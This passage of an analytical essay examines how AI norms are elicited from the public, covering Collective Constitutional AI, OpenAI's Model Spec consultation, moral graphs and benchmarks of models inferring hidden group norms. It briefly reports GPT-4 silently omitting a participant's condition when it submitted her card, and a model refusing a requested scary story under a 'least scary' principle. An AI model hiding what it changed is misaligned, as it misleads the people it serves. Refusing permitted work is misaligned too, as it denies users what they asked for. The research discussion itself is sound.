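GAC stands for group-aware consensus. A statement that 95 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B accept scores only 0.38. In an ordinary vote it would win about 76 per cent, since group A had 708 members and group B had 386. (These published sizes add up to more than the 1,002 participants.)

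The researchers kept statements that scored above 0.723. They chose that threshold to give the public's "constitution" 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. They then merged similar statements and rewrote each as an instruction for comparing two answers. For instance, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on its own, keeping everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public one gave more weight to objectivity and to accessibility for people with disabilities. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two models did about equally well in language and mathematics. Raters seem to have found the model trained on Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless, although the paper labels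 these scores inconsistently. The difference was 22 Elo points, which means the higher-rated model would win about 53 per cent of comparisons.

OpenAI's participants ranked four answers to each prompt and did not have to read the Model Spec. One answer came from GPT-4o, and the researchers had generated the other three to represent different opinions. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

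To close those gaps, OpenAI had a reasoning model propose new wording and keep the proposals that brought its own rankings closer to the participants'. A researcher also read the participants' responses and wrote proposals, which another model checked against the participants' stated reasons. The researcher inferred that participants would want an assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some changes, deferred others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news report, the company updated its guidelines on generating political content.

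### Should an assistant volunteer bad news?

The method can determine what the final text says. In an invented example, 60 people think an assistant should volunteer bad news to users, and 40 think it should wait to be asked.

If people split 60 to 40 in favor of "Volunteer bad news," the principle is adopted by majority vote. The 40 then lose in every case, including those where most of the 60 might have agreed with them.

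Group-aware consensus may produce no written rule where the two camps disagree. Suppose the software puts the camps in separate groups, and 95 per cent of the first and 10 per cent of the second accept a rule. That rule scores 0.095 (0.95 × 0.10). If 5 and 90 per cent accept the opposite rule, it scores 0.045, and neither is included. The assistant will still act one way or the other, depending on the rest of its training. In the actual vote, two rules failed for lack of consensus, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare.

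A context-dependent rule starts from cases. A user who is about to buy a house asks for help with the garden section of a surveyor's report, and the assistant notices that the foundations are sinking. Suppose 95 of the 100 people say it should tell her. Another user wants help with a birthday card for her father and pastes in test results which suggest, though she hasn't realised it, that he has only months to live. Here 85 say the assistant should not bring it up. A rule that fits both majorities is

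Volunteer(n) ↔ BadNews(n) ∧ CanStillAct(n)

where n is a piece of news. The two camps had been imagining different situations. But some people will object that the daughter can act too, by visiting her father sooner. Part of the disagreement has moved into the words "can still act", just as the mealtime rule left its hardest question inside "occupied".

A wiser-than ranking compares values instead. Under one camp's card, "Candour", the assistant looks for facts the user would be angry to discover later. Under the other's, "Gentleness", it looks for signs that she isn't ready to hear them. Under a third card, "Readiness", it considers what she already suspects and how much she wants to know. If most judges think people become wiser by moving from either of the first two cards to the third, PageRank with d = 0.85 gives "Readiness" a score of 0.57 and the others 0.21 each. "Readiness" then becomes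 the value for this context, and the original 60–40 split does not enter the calculation. The card still leaves a practical problem, because asking the house buyer whether she wants to hear about a defect reveals that there is one.

### Approval and prediction

In Klingefjord and colleagues' survey of participants in moral graph elicitation, 89.1 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their own value had ended up in a fair position on the graph. The process also got higher ratings than two Polis votes of 300 people each, which the researchers ran for comparison. But someone can find a process fair and still reject what a model does with its results. Researchers could test whether participants accept the model's answers by showing them new questions, each with answers written with and without the graph, and asking which answers are acceptable.

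A participant's approval of a card may mean little, as one published transcript shows. After a participant said she opposed abortion on religious grounds, GPT-4 drafted a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT would help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She accepted this only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. GPT-4 replied that the card would not guide interactions with all users, although the graph is meant to shape a model for everyone. She repeated her condition. There may be good grounds for refusing it, but GPT-4 thanked her and submitted the card without telling her that it had left the condition out.

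Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether cards carry over to new situations. Participants saw cards written for their chosen question mixed with cards written for the other two, and selected those that would be wise to apply. They selected 38.2 per cent of the cards written for their own question and 38.3 per cent of the others. The researchers take this as evidence that the cards generalise, but it could equally mean that the cards are too vague to fit any one situation especially well. Both readings are less certain because the software chose which cards to show partly by their similarity to the participant's own value.

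Klingefjord and colleagues criticize Collective Constitutional AI for vagueness. They unfairly list "The AI should not give advice" as an example of its shared values, but Huang and colleagues report that too few people agreed with this statement for it to be included. A better example is "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", which was included and could justify almost any answer.

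Another principle favours the response that is "least scary". When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public constitution refused, while the other model told one. Huang and colleagues present the refusal as consistent with the principle. The people who voted for the principle were probably thinking of an AI that frightens its users, and nobody asked them about scary stories that users request. The researchers acknowledge that people can agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it, and suggest asking future participants to judge particular cases. They did not directly measure whether the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this.

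OpenAI came closest to testing whether its text predicts people's judgements, because it compared the text with their judgements of actual answers. If the 80 per cent figure counts pairs of answers, guessing would score 50 per cent. Some of the remaining 30 points may not be due to the Model Spec, because OpenAI says the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the text. Having the same model rank the answers without the Model Spec would show how much the document adds. Knowing how often participants agreed with one another would also help, since no single ranking can match people who disagree.

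### The power of the drafter

Small edits can change what a rule requires. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI wanted the AI to "always identify itself as AI immediately", but the final principle favours the response that "most identifies that the response is coming from an AI". The edit dropped "always" and "immediately" and turned a requirement into a comparison between responses. If neither of two responses mentions that it comes from an AI, the final principle does not count against either.

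The researchers also influenced what people voted on by supplying 21 sample rules, at least nine of which reappear in the final constitution, alone or merged with similar ones. Huang and colleagues think the samples made little difference, because only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. This is plausible for rules against racism or cruelty, which somebody would surely have proposed anyway. It is less convincing for a more unusual sample rule, the one against giving information without high confidence in it.

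Their general reply is that they limited their own discretion. They selected statements by a numerical score, changed the wording as little as possible, and had two or three people work independently before agreeing on the edits. They also published the data and a record of how they merged statements, so outsiders can find and dispute changes like the one above.

In moral graph elicitation, GPT-4 has much of this power. It conducts the interviews, writes and merges the cards, and selects which pairs of cards could make a plausible story. The researchers designed the stories to make each move look like a gain in wisdom. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (2026) warns that language models can amplify dominant views and flatten disagreement in public debate, and a persuasive story could do both. Researchers could check for this by writing a second story in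 which the person moves the other way. If most judges also consider that person wiser, they are responding to the story more than to the values.

Klingefjord and colleagues accept that the stories may carry the model's bias and suggest replacing them with real accounts of people who changed their minds. They also point out that anyone can trace a card back to the participants behind it and that 95 per cent of participants felt well represented by their card after merging.

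OpenAI kept the final decision for itself. It argues that participants gave their individual preferences on specific prompts and did not necessarily consider wider dangers such as mass political persuasion. That is a good reason to reject some popular proposals, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI did not show participants the wording of the changes it was considering. Doing so would have been the most direct way to check whether it had understood what they meant. OpenAI lists this omission among the study's limitations.

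### Who took part

Huang and colleagues matched their sample to the American population by age, gender, income and region. But they admitted only people who had recently talked with friends or family about generative AI and had read news about it, because pilot runs without this filter produced more spam. They argue that the filter should not have biased the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker condition than having discussed generative AI and read about it. OpenAI required participants to read English, and about a third of them lived in the United States.

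The majority in a representative sample can still overrule small minorities. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that Collective Constitutional AI is a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus partly answers this objection, but it protects only the groups that the software finds, and in this case the software found two. Suppose a rule is bad for people with a failing memory, who make up 5 per cent of each group, and only they vote against it. Multiplying the two groups' approval rates gives the rule a score of 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90, so it passes easily.

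Participants also had little time to learn from one another. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that people need time to understand other views and revise their own, and that a compressed process loses the changes of mind that make deliberation valuable. In Klingefjord and colleagues' study, 70.3 per cent of participants said they had learned something about other people's values, but they learned it from cards and stories written by GPT-4, without talking to anyone who disagreed with them. Huang and colleagues suggest adding deliberation, as does OpenAI.

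### Keeping disagreement in the text

A newer proposal, *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026), would not force every disagreement into a single rule. Its example is Denmark, which might write a constitution for its own AI model. The constitution would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. An underdetermined provision deliberately leaves the matter open until someone uses the model in a particular setting.

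A contested provision has a main version and at least one minority version, with a record of who supports each and why. For example, the main version of a provision on bad news might be "Volunteer bad news if the user can still act on it", and the minority version "Wait until the user asks." A provision counts as contested only if a recognisable group still disagrees with it after informed discussion, and the disagreement is about values rather than facts. The same committee drafts every version, because a separate body might write the minority's text badly. People can also use the record to check whether one group's views keep ending up as the minority version.

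This makes the document more honest, but it doesn't settle what the assistant should do when it notices the sinking foundations. Beltoft and colleagues leave that decision to the people who train and deploy the model. The assistant could present both positions, follow the main version by default or refer the matter to a person.

Beltoft and colleagues' evidence comes from a simulation in which the constitution stayed stable when half the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, provided that three quarters of the committee acted in good faith. No real citizens took part, so the simulation tested resistance to sabotage, not whether people would recognise their own standards in the text. The researchers also concede that whoever designs such a process makes choices about values before anyone has authorised them to.

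*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes letting many communities set their own standards, with no single institution in charge. Fewer people would have to agree on each set of standards, and a care home could write its own. A resident and her daughter might still disagree about whether the robot should tell the resident that a friend down the corridor has died.

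## Can unwritten norms of communication be recovered?

Unwritten norms of communication are hard to elicit because they depend on the speaker's role, the audience, the timing and the history between the people involved. For example, before telling a care home resident that her friend has died, a good carer would find out whether the family wants the news shared, wait until the resident's visitors had left, remember how she took the last death, and choose the words carefully. Words that are kind from a carer who has known the resident for years may be shocking from a robot.

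A newcomer also learns very little from breaking such a norm. *Reading the Room* cites research showing that people often enforce norms through silence, avoidance or exclusion, and that online communities tend to remove or ignore an offending message without explanation. A carer who is too blunt with a colleague may notice only that the colleague no longer tells her things. Knowing how blunt to be is also part of what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, which he doubts anyone can make explicit.

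### The five parts of an information norm

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity gives some of these norms a structure. She introduced it in a 2004 article and developed it in her book *Privacy in Context* (2009). In her view, privacy means that information flows appropriately, and what is appropriate depends on the norms of a setting such as medicine or friendship. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) lists the five parts of such a norm: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the "transmission principle" (the terms on which the information passes, such as "with consent" or "with notice").

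Changing one part of a norm can change the rest. In an example from *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (2016), a patient tells his doctor about his health in confidence, so the doctor may not pass it on. If he tells a friend instead, the information may be shared on terms of reciprocity, because friends expect to hear about each other's problems.

*Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) writes a norm of this kind as (s, r, u, a, t), for sender, recipient, subject, attribute and transmission principle. For the death in the care home, that might be

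(carer, resident, friend, death, once the family agrees)

An interviewer can then vary one part at a time, asking whether the robot may be the sender, whether it may tell a visitor who asks where the friend is, and whether it may mention the cause of death. Researchers already question people this way, using short scenarios. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of Privacy Regulation* (2019) compares parents' norms about internet-connected toys with an American children's privacy law. It also gives the example of someone who is happy for a search engine to use their browsing history to improve results, but not to target advertising. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) focuses on the terms, studying whether anonymity, confidentiality, consent or getting something in return makes sharing chatbot data more acceptable.

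With four senders, five recipients, three subjects, six types of information and five sets of terms, this structure gives 4 × 5 × 3 × 6 × 5 = 1,800 possible scenarios. Starting from one familiar case and changing one part at a time takes only 3 + 4 + 2 + 5 + 4 = 18 more questions. But this method will miss any norm that depends on a combination of parts, for example that the robot may mention a death to the friend's daughter but not its cause.

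Contextual integrity helps less with norms about manner, such as how bluntly to deliver bad news. These norms apply even when the sender, recipient and information stay the same. An interviewer could add "gently" or "not on the day of the funeral" to the terms, since the theory doesn't limit what they can include, but the five-part structure wouldn't prompt her to think of either.

*Understanding Privacy Norms through Web Forms* (2024) looks for norms in existing practice instead of asking people. A web form shows who collects which information and for what purpose, as when a bank asks new clients for a tax number to verify their identity. This evidence is plentiful, but it shows only what organisations ask for, and people may fill in a field they think the website should not include.

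### A newcomer that could not ask

*Reading the Room* tests how well a language model can learn a group's norm by watching and taking part. Two models discuss hard multiple-choice questions while following a rule that a third model, the newcomer, has not been told. If the newcomer's message obeys the rule, the others share their reasoning, which improves the newcomer's answers. Otherwise, they reply "No response."

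The researchers prepared 48 rules, such as including the symbol ±, writing fewer than 30 words, or replacing "and" with the made-up word "drendal". They made the rules pointless so that the newcomer could not have learned them in training. Over 50 questions, the newcomer mostly watched at first, then took part more and more.

A newcomer with only a record of its last ten discussions seldom followed the rule, even when it ran on a version of Claude Sonnet, and it answered fewer than 30 per cent of questions correctly. The researchers then added a component that edits the newcomer's message before the others see it. The simplest version gives a language model some transcripts of the group and asks it to make the message consistent with them. Other versions infer a rule and then apply it. One of these compares messages that the group accepted with ones it rejected, and another tracks what each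 member seems to believe the rule is.

The simplest version worked best, with about 61 per cent of its messages following the rule on average. A version that wrote down a rule before applying it scored 12 per cent with GPT-5 Nano and 6 per cent with Qwen3 8B, both small models, but 63 per cent with the stronger Gemma 4 31B. The weaker models could imitate the group better than they could describe what it was doing. An eliciting system has to describe the norm, so a model that imitates well may still draft a poor rule.

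Results also varied widely between rules. The components followed rules about adding a symbol or phrase 61 per cent of the time, but those requiring an exact count only 17 per cent of the time. Some of the differences seem arbitrary. With Qwen3 8B, the simplest component began messages with the required word 62 per cent of the time when that word was "gramblix", but only 2 per cent of the time when it was "zorbax".

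Part of the components' advantage may come from their instructions, which tell them to match the group's communication patterns or to find its hidden criterion. The memory-only newcomer's instructions do not mention norms or patterns. The experiment does not separate the effect of this hint from that of the components' design.

### Copying habits along with the rule

In a second experiment, individual members of the group also had habits that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these habits, and those that followed the real rule best tended to copy the most. In one case, the rule was to include a lightning bolt. The component's written description correctly required the bolt, but it also required a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish".

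The researchers then made copying disadvantageous by limiting messages to 200 words and giving the group members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Children copy pointless actions less when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, but the models did not become more selective. With Gemma 4 31B, the newcomer's accuracy and its rate of following the rule both fell by more than half.

A system that drafts norms from a care home's records could likewise take the night staff's habit of leaving a door ajar to be a rule, unless it asked whether anyone would mind if the door were closed. The newcomer could not ask such a question, but it could have dropped one habit at a time and watched for the reply "No response."

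*Reading the Room* therefore tests observation and participation, but not questioning. Adding questions would not make it a good test of questioning, because the other models, like the simulated developer in the Lean study, could have answered from their instructions.

Real groups also react to breaches in more varied ways. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) placed language models as newcomers in simulated group chats, where other members might correct, mock or ignore them for breaking a hidden norm. The models backed down after about 80 per cent of direct rebukes but only 61 per cent of mocking replies. These figures may overstate what the models learned, because an apology counts as backing down and a model can apologise without having identified the norm it broke.

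### An office that points to the manual

*LoSoNA* uses norms that could plausibly exist in real groups. Each of its 38 scenarios contains a group chat whose members follow an unstated norm, and the model has to write the next message. In the office channel, colleagues answer questions by pointing to a resource. One engineer asks for the passing score of a certification exam, and a colleague says that the certification website has it. Later someone asks when another team's rollout starts, and the reply is that it's in the release calendar. Finally, Javi asks which category to use when claiming the education stipend, and the model must answer as Tariq, a colleague. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the norm by replying that the HR wiki documents it, while Qwen 2.5 broke the norm by naming a category.

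Eight models followed the local norm in 33 per cent of scenarios on average when asked only for the next message. With a hint that the chat might contain a repeated pattern or norm, the average rose to 46 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 37 to 84 per cent and Claude Fable 5 from 47 to 82, while GPT-5.5 barely changed and Mistral Medium 3.1 got worse. Models could score close to 100 per cent if the instructions told them to find similar earlier messages and copy the pattern. For the strongest models, the main obstacle seems to be recognising that the earlier messages should govern their reply.

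The researchers made the test difficult by discarding scenarios in which an earlier Gemini model followed the norm without seeing any examples of it. The low scores without a hint therefore do not show how often models offend people in ordinary chats. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all the replies, including its own. Its verdicts matched a human's on 85 of 100 replies, and it was stricter in most of the disagreements. Using Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge gave the same overall pattern.

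*LoSoNA* does not involve interviews, but its office shows why the choice of question matters. The answers below are invented.

| Question to a member of the channel | Likely answer | What the interviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| What are the rules here? | "Be respectful and stay on topic." | Nothing about the norm |
| Should colleagues help each other? | "Of course." | Nothing, since members regard a pointer as help |
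| May you reply by pointing to the manual? | "Sure, we do it all the time." | A pointer is allowed, but a direct answer might be too |
| Javi asks for the stipend category and you know it. What do you write? | "It's in the HR wiki." | What she does, but not whether doing otherwise would be wrong |
| Tariq just tells Javi the category. Would anyone mind? | "A bit. Then people stop looking things up." | The norm and the reason for it |
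| The site is down and Marcus needs a command now. Do you send him to the manual? | "God, no. I'd paste it." | An exception |

The third question misses the norm because it asks what is permitted, and the norm is about what is wrong. A system that recorded only the permission would let an assistant answer every question directly. The last two answers support a stronger rule:

BasicQuestion(q) ∧ Documented(q) ∧ ¬Urgent(q) → PointToSource(q) ∧ ¬Answer(q)

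Further cases could test each condition. Colleagues may be gentler with a newcomer on her first day, or may answer a question that isn't basic, such as why the software works as it does. The interviewer would also have to find out, preferably with examples, how short a pointer can be before it becomes rude.

A system that assumes answering questions is helpful is least likely to think of the useful question, because it may never consider that an answer could give offence. The channel's history could suggest the question, since three members have held back answers they probably knew. The interviewer can then ask whether they did so because of a norm, out of habit or because everyone is busy. Drafting rules from repeated corrections would work less well here, because colleagues who dislike Tariq's reply may never correct him.

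### When the drafter supplies its own manners

Some workplace norms are harder to ask about because members would rather not admit to them. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from Robert Jackall's 1988 study of corporate managers. Jackall found that a manager who discovers a serious problem cannot report it directly, because that could make the boss look negligent for missing it. The manager instead lets the news spread informally until the right people know and nobody is on record as having delivered it. If asked how to report a problem, those managers might well say to do it promptly and not mention this practice.

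Nguyen and colleagues built a game in which the player writes emails as a human resources officer. In one of its five scenarios, a newly hired engineer wants a private office, which company policy reserves for managers, and the player has to refuse without dampening his enthusiasm. GPT-4o plays the recipient and judges whether the email succeeds.

In an analysis of more than 600 emails, those written by people succeeded 23.5 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for Qwen 3 and 54 per cent for Kimi K2, the two best models. People's emails ranged from warm to curt and from casual to formal, while the models' were mostly formal and empathetic. When models rewrote people's emails, they made them more formal and empathetic, and the results often did better than emails written by either people or models alone.

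The email scores measure what GPT-4o rewards, so they do not establish that models write better workplace emails. The readers were models too, and nobody from a real workplace judged whether an email was acceptable. Some players had also become curt after failing repeatedly, which was more a reaction to the game than an example of how people write at work.

Models also differ in how they judge good manners. A player could try to soften the refusal by reminding Sam that his new salary is higher than his old one. Smaller models tended to judge this approach favorably and larger ones unfavorably, while the researchers found it tactless. Across the whole study, more capable judges agreed more with one another about which emails succeeded. Their agreement reached a Krippendorff's α of about 0.5, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. If companies use such models to draft,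 filter and answer email, the models' shared standards could become the norm, whether or not employees would have chosen them.

A drafting system could bring the same taste into a specification. For the office channel, it might write, "When a colleague asks a question, answer clearly and kindly, and link to the documentation." Members could easily approve this, because few people object to clarity or kindness, and might not notice that it requires the direct answers they avoid.

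The defaults of current models make this a realistic concern. Jacniacki and Bilski tested pairs of opposite norms and found that models complied 99 per cent of the time when a group used informal address, but only 64 per cent when it used formal address. The models also did better in groups that wanted full answers than in those that wanted brief ones. In the emails, the models were formal by default. The bias therefore depends on the setting, and telling a drafting system to be less formal would not remove it.

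A test on held-out cases might not reveal whether a system has learned a group's norm or only general good manners. Suppose the two agree on 16 of 20 cases. A system that ignored what the members told it and wrote down good manners would still score 80 per cent. Only the other four cases show whether it learned anything about this group. *LoSoNA* discards scenarios that a model gets right without seeing the group, which would be a good way to choose such cases. An interviewer could also show members the draft norm alongside its opposite, such as "Give the link and leave out the answer", and ask which one a colleague would get into trouble for following.

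### Compliments on paper and in conversation

Linguists have compared how people say they would reply to a compliment with how they do reply. Golato (2003), in *Studying compliment responses*, gave Germans a commonly used type of written questionnaire, which describes a situation and leaves a line for the reply. The situations were designed to match ones from recorded conversations. People wrote versions of "thank you" on the questionnaire and never ignored a compliment, but in the recorded conversations, people did not thank the speaker, and some ignored the compliment. Golato concludes that written answers reflect people's accumulated experience of language and are a poor guide to how they use it.

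Le reports a similar contrast for Chinese. Earlier research, much of it based on elicited examples or field notes, described compliments as formulaic, but recordings of more than 200 speakers in Shanghai and other cities showed much more variety.

*The Naturalized Role-play*, a study Tran first presented in 2003, compared more methods, using Vietnamese students in Australia who spoke advanced English. Some filled in a questionnaire and some acted out a conversation. Others took part in a disguised role-play, in which they concentrated on tasks such as giving directions to a bookshop while the other speaker slipped in compliments. None of them guessed that Tran was studying their replies to the compliments. Tran also noted down replies by Vietnamese speakers of English in everyday life.

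| Reply to a compliment | Questionnaire | Open role-play | Disguised role-play | Everyday life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 84% | 48% | 24% | 21% |
| Disagreement | 13% | 19% | 31% | 33% |
| Playing it down | 15% | 22% | 34% | 36% |
| Silence, laughter or a change of subject | 0% | 8% | 16% | 14% |
| Number of replies | 80 | 64 | 80 | 42 |

Some replies fit more than one row. A typical questionnaire answer to a compliment about a car was "Thank you", while in everyday life one person replied, "Not at all. It caused me a lot of trouble." The groups were small and contained different people, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference in how often people said thanks. The zero for silence is weaker evidence, because people are likely to write something when a questionnaire gives them a blank line.

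Observing people seems to predict their behaviour when asking them doesn't, but it may not be the better way to find norms. Tran also found that Australians speaking English gave thanks for compliments 67 per cent of the time, while Vietnamese speakers talking to one another in Vietnamese did so only 2 per cent of the time. The students may therefore have written down what they thought English speakers expected, but spoken much as they would at home. If so, the questionnaire recorded their slightly exaggerated idea of the Australian norm, and the field notes recorded a Vietnamese habit. Neither source shows whether an Australian would have minded hearing about the car's problems.

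### A direct comparison

Anyone drafting rules needs to know whether interviewing a group's members or observing them produces more accurate rules, but these studies don't test this. No published experiment seems to have drafted one rule from each method and tested both against the members' own judgements of new cases.

Such an experiment could use 40 established work teams, each with several months of chat history. For each team, the same language model would write four sets of rules of equal length. The first would be a guess based only on a one-line description of the team. The second would use interviews with three members, the third would use the chat history, and the fourth would use interviews by someone who had already read the chat history.

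Members who had not been interviewed would then judge new messages as acceptable or unacceptable in their own channel. The researchers would choose ten cases per team on which the model's unaided guess and the team's practice seemed to differ. Someone who did not know where each set of rules came from would apply it to the cases. A method's contribution would be

gain = agreement with members using its rules − agreement using the guess

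Members would judge some cases again two weeks later to show how consistent their verdicts are. The researchers should also apply each team's rules to another team. Rules that worked equally well there would describe general office manners rather than norms specific to the first team.

With 400 cases in total, the margin of error on the difference between two methods would be about 7 percentage points if the cases were independent. It would probably be larger, because cases from the same team resemble each other. So 400 cases would be enough to detect a large advantage but not a small one.

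If interviews alone did best, members would be able to state most of these norms when asked. If the chat history did best, members would be following standards they could not describe or would not admit to. If the combined method clearly did best, that would support using observation to find possible norms and questioning to decide which ones people hold.

Reading the chat history is also a flow of information, and members wrote those messages to colleagues under terms that did not include an outside researcher or a language model. The researchers would need everyone's consent, and the teams that gave it might be unusually open. They should also use messages written before they asked, since people who know that their manners are being studied may thank each other more often.
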